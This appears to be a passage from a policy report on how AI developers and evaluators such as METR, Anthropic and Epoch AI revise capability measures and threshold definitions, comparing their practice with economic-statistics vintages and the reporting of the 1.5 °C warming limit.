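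A phrase can also influence decisions by drawing attention to either the chance that something is true or the chance that it isn't. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) asked people whether a friend should try a medical treatment. People were far more likely to recommend it when told there was "some possibility" it would help than when told this was "quite uncertain", though they understood the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. In the same way, "we cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold" draws attention to the danger, while "we have no definitive evidence that the model has crossed it" draws attention to the lack of proof. OpenAI and Anthropic could truthfully have used either sentence about several of their models.

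Numerical ranges can also mislead. If people trust a figure with a range almost as much as one without, as they did in the same experiments, they will probably also trust a range that is much too narrow. METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol would have misled readers this way if METR hadn't published the alternatives beside it.

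## Keeping reports comparable when definitions change

A range describes the uncertainty in one report. Most readers also want to know whether a developer's models have moved closer to a threshold since the previous report, so they need to know why the figures changed. The developer may have built a more capable model, measured the same model differently, or redefined the threshold.

Suppose the developer in the invented example reports a score of 60 against a threshold of 80 in spring. In autumn it reports that a new model scored 78 against a threshold of 90. The testers have also switched to the better prompt, with which the old model scores 68, so only 10 of the 18 points gained come from the new model. The gap to the threshold shrank from 20 points to 12, and the table breaks down that change.

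| What changed | How the developer can isolate it | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement | Test the old model with the new prompt (60 becomes 68) | 8 points smaller |
| The model | Test both models with the new prompt (68 against 78) | 10 points smaller |
| The threshold | Apply both definitions to the same score (80 becomes 90) | 10 points larger |

The new model is only 10 points better than the old one, but the developer has to retest the old one to find that out. Under the spring definition, the new model would be just 2 points below the threshold. People deciding on safeguards should know that, even if they agree the new definition is better.

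### Vintages

Governments revise economic statistics for years after they first publish them, so economists keep dated editions, called vintages. In 2012 Britain's Office for National Statistics reported that the economy had shrunk for several quarters in a row, which met the usual definition of a recession. In June 2013 it revised a fall of 0.1% in one of those quarters to zero, so the figures no longer showed a recession. Anyone who has only the newest figures will struggle to understand why British politicians argued about a recession in 2012.

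A vintage, meaning the figures as published on a given date, shows what people knew when they made a decision, but not why later figures differ. To explain the difference, a developer has to test old models with the new method and publish the old and new series side by side. It also needs to keep a change log of the date, reason and size of each revision. If the threshold itself has changed, the developer should restate its past verdicts under the new definition.

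### METR's two revisions

METR has done most of this for its time horizon, which it revised twice in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes on the first version of the test and 320 minutes on version 1.1, introduced in January. For the new version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 102 were unchanged.

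METR's switch of testing software also affected the estimates. On the old tasks, it lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by 19 minutes, from 289 to 270. The new tasks then raised it by 50 minutes, to 320. Luck in individual runs could account for some of both changes.

The order of the steps can affect this kind of breakdown. METR tested o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with every combination of tasks and software.

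| o3's 50% time horizon | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new software lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks but raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Because the software's effect depended on the tasks, it was useful that METR published all four figures, one for each combination of software and task set.

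Horizon estimates for some other models changed much more than the estimate for Opus 4.5. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. From the GPT-4 of March 2023 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold by the old figures and 61-fold by the new ones. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That is about 20% shorter, which means growth is about 26% faster, although METR described progress as 20% more rapid.

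The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but METR points out that this is only weakly reassuring, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two versions share many tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it acknowledges a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". Bridgman would have insisted on a new name for the new quantity, and METR's version number roughly serves as one.

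A revision like this can change which model first crossed a threshold, and when. Suppose a developer had set a threshold of 3 hours. In the first version, GPT-5 was below it, and the first model above it was Opus 4.5, from November 2025. In version 1.1, GPT-5 was already above it in August 2025, three months before anyone using the first version would have reported a crossing.

The March revision corrected a mistake in METR's calculation. METR explains that a penalty on steep curves had made every model's success curve slightly too flat. As a result, horizons were too long for strong models and tended to be too short for weak ones, so progress between them looked a little faster than it was.

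Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would have lowered GPT-5's horizon from 214 minutes to 171, back below the hypothetical 3-hour threshold. Only a 10% cut would have been needed to return Opus 4.5's horizon to almost exactly its original 289 minutes.

METR had published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days before the correction. Aigazine reported it as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. After the correction, the estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% less. Each figure was correct for its date, but someone who saw both might think that the model had got worse or that the news report was wrong.

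The estimates from before and after the correction are harder to tell apart than they should be. METR kept the label "1.1", so 14.5 hours and 12 hours are both version 1.1 results. METR wrote in its update log on 3 March that it had "corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", but did not say how large the effect was. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the change only as "a modelling error correction". The full explanation, with old and new values for every model, came out on 20 March. A label such as "1.1.1" and the words "recent models down by up to 20%" would have helped people who never saw that post.

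Even the organisation that produces a measure can mix up its versions. In September 2026, METR's page showed version 1.1 by default, but an answer further down still gave GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, the old figure. Anyone can check such figures, though, because the page lets readers switch to the first version and links to the data and code.

These revisions have a limited effect on forecasts because horizons are growing quickly. In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) observed that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut sets a model back by less than six weeks, and GPT-5's 55% rise moves it forward by about two and a half months. But a 20% change can reverse the answer for a developer that has to decide this week whether a model is over a threshold.

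More revisions are likely. One alternative curve that METR tried in March, which has the same steepness for every model, predicted results on tasks held back from the calculation better than any other method. METR's figures imply that this curve would put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Adopting it would make the series more accurate, but METR would have to restate every horizon again. METR could limit the disruption as statistical offices do, by saving up improvements and introducing them together on a fixed date, while correcting outright errors immediately.

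### Joining old results to new ones

Evaluators can't always retest old models. METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 models in its first version. Some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR ran the original GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew them, but had to use the old software. A developer has an advantage because it can keep its own old models and test them whenever it likes.

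The simplest way to fill the gaps is to splice the two series together. METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used new ones for later models. The spliced trend since 2019 had the same doubling time as the old trend, 196 days. Splicing makes such agreement more likely, because the earliest models have the most influence on the slope of a line that goes back to 2019, and their values did not change.

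A more careful method is to convert the old values. When statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, they measure both baskets in one period and multiply the older figures by the ratio. This works well if the ratio is about the same for everything being measured. In METR's case, the ratio of new to old horizons ranged from 0.42 for one version of GPT-4 to 1.55 for GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with an old horizon of 173 minutes, would have converted to 192 minutes using the ratio for Opus 4.5 and 268 using the ratio for GPT-5. METR added the model to the new series a few days later, which was much better than choosing between those ratios.

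Capabilities indices estimate model capability and benchmark difficulty together, so the series continues without a separate conversion when someone adds a harder benchmark. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this without assuming how a model's performance depends on its training compute or on task length.

Epoch AI explains that scores in its Epoch Capabilities Index may shift when new results come in, even for models with no new results of their own. These shifts are usually small, but they affect any threshold written as a score. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, a score of 150. Its rough plan is to keep those two scores fixed as it adds benchmarks.

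When a scale fixes the scores of two models, revising their underlying values changes the scores of the others. Suppose the underlying calculation puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0, GPT-5 at 2 and a newer model at 3, and their published scores are 130, 150 and 160. New data then lower GPT-5's underlying value to 1.9. GPT-5 still scores 150, because Epoch has fixed its score there, but the newer model's score rises to 161.6 although nobody has retested it. If a developer had set a threshold at 161, this revision would have put the newer model over it.

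Manifold's forecasting question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* includes a rule for changes to the index. If Epoch changes its method, scale or benchmarks, the official scores at the end of the year will count. The person who settles the question may adjust the scores if they come to mean something different. This leaves room for dispute, but the forecasters knew the rule when they placed their bets. A developer that defines a threshold in terms of an index should also state which edition counts and who decides how to apply the threshold if the scale changes.

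### How Anthropic announced its new wordings

When METR revised a measurement, anyone with its data could recalculate the result. Anthropic's rewordings of its automated-research threshold are harder to follow because people have to work out for themselves which models and situations each wording would cover.

When it introduced the April 2026 wording, Anthropic said on its website that it had made "two minor updates" after readers pointed out unclear language, and that neither would "significantly change the substance" of the policy. Its example, that doubling researchers' productivity would not count, did clarify the wording.

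In the policy's change log, Anthropic used similar language but added that the new definition "involves some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent". The two statements are consistent if the substantive changes were not significant. But the announcement did not mention that Anthropic had replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace it would expect without AI. That change could reverse a verdict, as it does in the second invented world described earlier, and people who read only the website would have had no reason to look for it.

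The log entry for May is also too brief. Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Under version 3.1, from April, a model met this threshold if it could significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the new wording, weapons comparable to COVID-19 are enough, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. Lowering the severity makes the threshold easier to reach, but the new ability requirement probably makes it harder. Anthropic didn't say which effect it expected to be larger for its current models.

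The July entry is better because Anthropic described the case that prompted the change, explained why it excluded that case, and admitted that the threshold was hard to define. But the entry leaves out the change from "could" to "likely" in the condition about further acceleration.

People need a redline, a copy of the text that marks every addition and deletion, to catch small changes like this one. By May 2026, Anthropic had published redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, its two biggest rewrites. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read because nearly every line would be marked, so a table showing what happened to each old commitment would be more useful.

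### Was Anthropic moving the line?

The most serious charge against a developer that rewords its thresholds is that it moves them further away whenever its models get close. Critics of Anthropic's February rewrite argued more broadly that a commitment was never real if the company can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

The timing of the later changes invites suspicion. Anthropic introduced the April wording in the same month as Claude Mythos Preview and the July wording in the same month as Claude Opus 5. It almost certainly had early results for each model when it settled the corresponding wording.

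Anthropic's defence is that nobody could have written a good definition years in advance. In its explanation of the February rewrite, Anthropic reported that fixed capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them. In biology, for example, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

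This is a good reason to improve a definition, but Anthropic also gave a different kind of reason. Some of the safeguards it had planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It considered defining those safeguards so that they would be easy to achieve, but decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy. Difficult or expensive safeguards can justify changing what a company does after it crosses a threshold, but not where the threshold is, because the danger stays the same. Anthropic changed both in the same rewrite, so it's hard to tell how much each reason contributed.

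One way to test the charge is to apply the different wordings to the same evidence. The table does this using METR's October 2026 estimate that Anthropic's index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, along with the rough calculations from earlier in this report. For the 2018–2024 baseline, we assume that Anthropic sped up in 2024 as much as the rest of the field did.

| Wording | Baseline | October's pace compared with the baseline | Fast enough? |
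|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 and March 2025 | Growth in effective compute, 2018–2024 | Unknown, because an index score can't be converted into effective compute | Unknown |
| February 2026 | AI progress, 2018–2024 | About 3.6× | Yes |
| April 2026 | Expected pace without AI | Between about 1.5× and 2.4× | Depends on how much of the pace is due to AI |
| July 2026 | Expected pace without AI, and the fastest extended pace without it | Between about 1.5× and 2.4×, and about 1.9× | Narrowly no, on the central estimate |

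These figures cover only the pace, and under every wording an assessor would also have to decide how far AI was responsible. Based on these figures, Anthropic would probably have met the February standard for pace easily but fallen just short of the July one. So in practice, the rewordings did move the threshold further from the company.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to avoid the threshold. The 2018–2024 baseline was poor because it would have counted the whole field's acceleration in 2024 as new. Anthropic also declared the threshold met in November under the stricter July wording, which would be strange if it had rewritten the policy to avoid doing so. But in February it had weakened the consequences of crossing the threshold, so it had less to lose from the declaration than it would have under the old policy.

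The published record fits an honest attempt to fix a bad definition at least as well as it fits an evasion, and outsiders can't settle the question with what Anthropic has released. They could get much closer if it published the following with each change:

- the old and new texts side by side, with every difference marked
- an example that the old wording gets wrong
- the verdict on each current model under both wordings
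- the date when the company began to consider the change, and which test results it had by then

The last item would be the most revealing and probably the least welcome. A company that drafted a new definition before testing a model is in a much stronger position than one that drafted it afterwards. Anthropic's rules require less. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new text, with a record of the changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object. A notice period of a few weeks would make it harder to change a definition just before a difficult verdict.

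METR's practice of publishing two versions of a review is a good model for developers presenting verdicts under two definitions. METR reviewed both the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the version it received on 3 March, and each review has an appendix explaining how the two differ. METR also promised a further update if anything in the final public version materially affected its opinion.

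### The 1.5 °C limit

Climate scientists have spent years working out how to report how close the world is to a limit that isn't fully defined. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above "pre-industrial levels", but they didn't specify which years count as pre-industrial or how long warming has to stay above 1.5 °C to count as crossing the limit.

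The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the average temperature from 1850 to 1900 as its baseline. This is the earliest period with thermometer readings from enough of the world, but factories had been burning coal for decades by then. The IPCC estimates that the world had already warmed by about 0.1 °C since 1750, with a likely range of −0.1 to +0.3 °C. Scientists kept the later baseline because they can measure it better, and they publish the uncertainty about the earlier period separately. Anthropic had a similar choice between a baseline it could observe and one closer to what it cared about. In April it chose the second, the pace without AI, which nobody can observe.

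The averaging period matters because temperatures vary from year to year. El Niño, a warm phase of the Pacific Ocean, can raise the global temperature by 0.1 °C or more for a year. The IPCC therefore uses 20-year averages and dates a crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average is above the limit. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, estimated that 2024 was 1.55 ± 0.13 °C warmer than the baseline, which probably made it the first calendar year above 1.5 °C. But the WMO estimated long-term warming at the time to be between 1.34 and 1.41 °C, so the world had probably not crossed the limit by the IPCC's definition.

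In January 2026, the WMO estimated 1.44 °C for 2025 and an average of 1.48 °C for 2023 to 2025. A reader who followed only single years might have thought the world had crossed the limit in 2024 and gone back below it in 2025. The 20-year average prevents that mistake. Anthropic's policy only partly protects against this kind of mistake. It requires the observed baseline to cover at least three generations of models but doesn't specify how long the doubled pace has to last.

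Different research groups also get slightly different temperatures from much the same raw readings. For 2024, the American agencies NASA and NOAA estimated 1.47 and 1.46 °C, while Europe's Copernicus service estimated 1.60 °C and the research group Berkeley Earth 1.62 °C. The groups agree closely about recent decades but less about the nineteenth century, when there were few readings from the Arctic and the southern oceans. The WMO combined six datasets for its 2024 figure, and the separate results are public. The WMO reports this method spread much as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, except that the WMO also endorses a combined estimate.

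When methods for estimating warming improve, the IPCC separates the effect of the new methods from actual warming. Its 2021 report gave a higher figure for past warming than its 2013 report. Most of the increase came from hotter years, but the IPCC attributed about 0.1 °C to better methods and new datasets. At recent rates, the world takes about four or five years to warm by 0.1 °C, so a reader who mistook this revision for new warming would have greatly overestimated how fast the world was approaching the limit.

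If the crossing came in 2030, the 20-year average would not confirm it until about 2040. Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office and colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2023 to average the last ten years of observations with forecasts for the next ten. The result is centred on the present, so it can show a crossing as it happens. At the time, their method put warming at about 1.26 °C, with a range from 1.13 to 1.43 °C.

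The proposal introduces forecast errors, but confines them to one half of the calculation. People can later replace the forecast with observations and see how much the result changes. The proposal also came before the long-term average was close enough to 1.5 °C for the choice of method to determine whether warming had reached that level.

Anthropic could report its own threshold in this way. The passage quoted from its November filing gave no figures for the observed or expected pace. Suppose it had reported an observed pace of 1.9 times the baseline for the past year and a forecast of 2.3 times for the next. The average would be 2.1, just over the threshold. Readers would know that the result depended on the forecast, which they could check a year later.

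### Why AI thresholds are harder

Global temperature is a physical quantity that exists whatever baseline and averaging period scientists choose. Better coverage of the Arctic brings their estimates closer to the actual temperature. The pace of AI progress may not be a single quantity, so one capabilities index could show that it has doubled while another shows that it hasn't, even if neither contains errors.

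Climate scientists also have several datasets maintained by different institutions. These share many weather stations and ship records, so they are not fully independent, but comparing them usually reveals a mistake by one group. Anthropic's internal index has no such counterparts, because Epoch's index uses mostly different benchmarks and METR's investigation relied on evidence that Anthropic supplied. If Anthropic's records contained a systematic error, outsiders might have no way to notice.

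Finally, nobody who reports on the 1.5 °C limit controls the whole process. Oil-producing countries would benefit from a lower reported temperature and campaigners might prefer a higher one, but neither group calculates it, and no government can rewrite the Paris Agreement on its own. By contrast, Anthropic had investors to consider in the autumn of 2026, and it also trains the models, holds most of the data, defines the threshold and announces whether it has crossed it.
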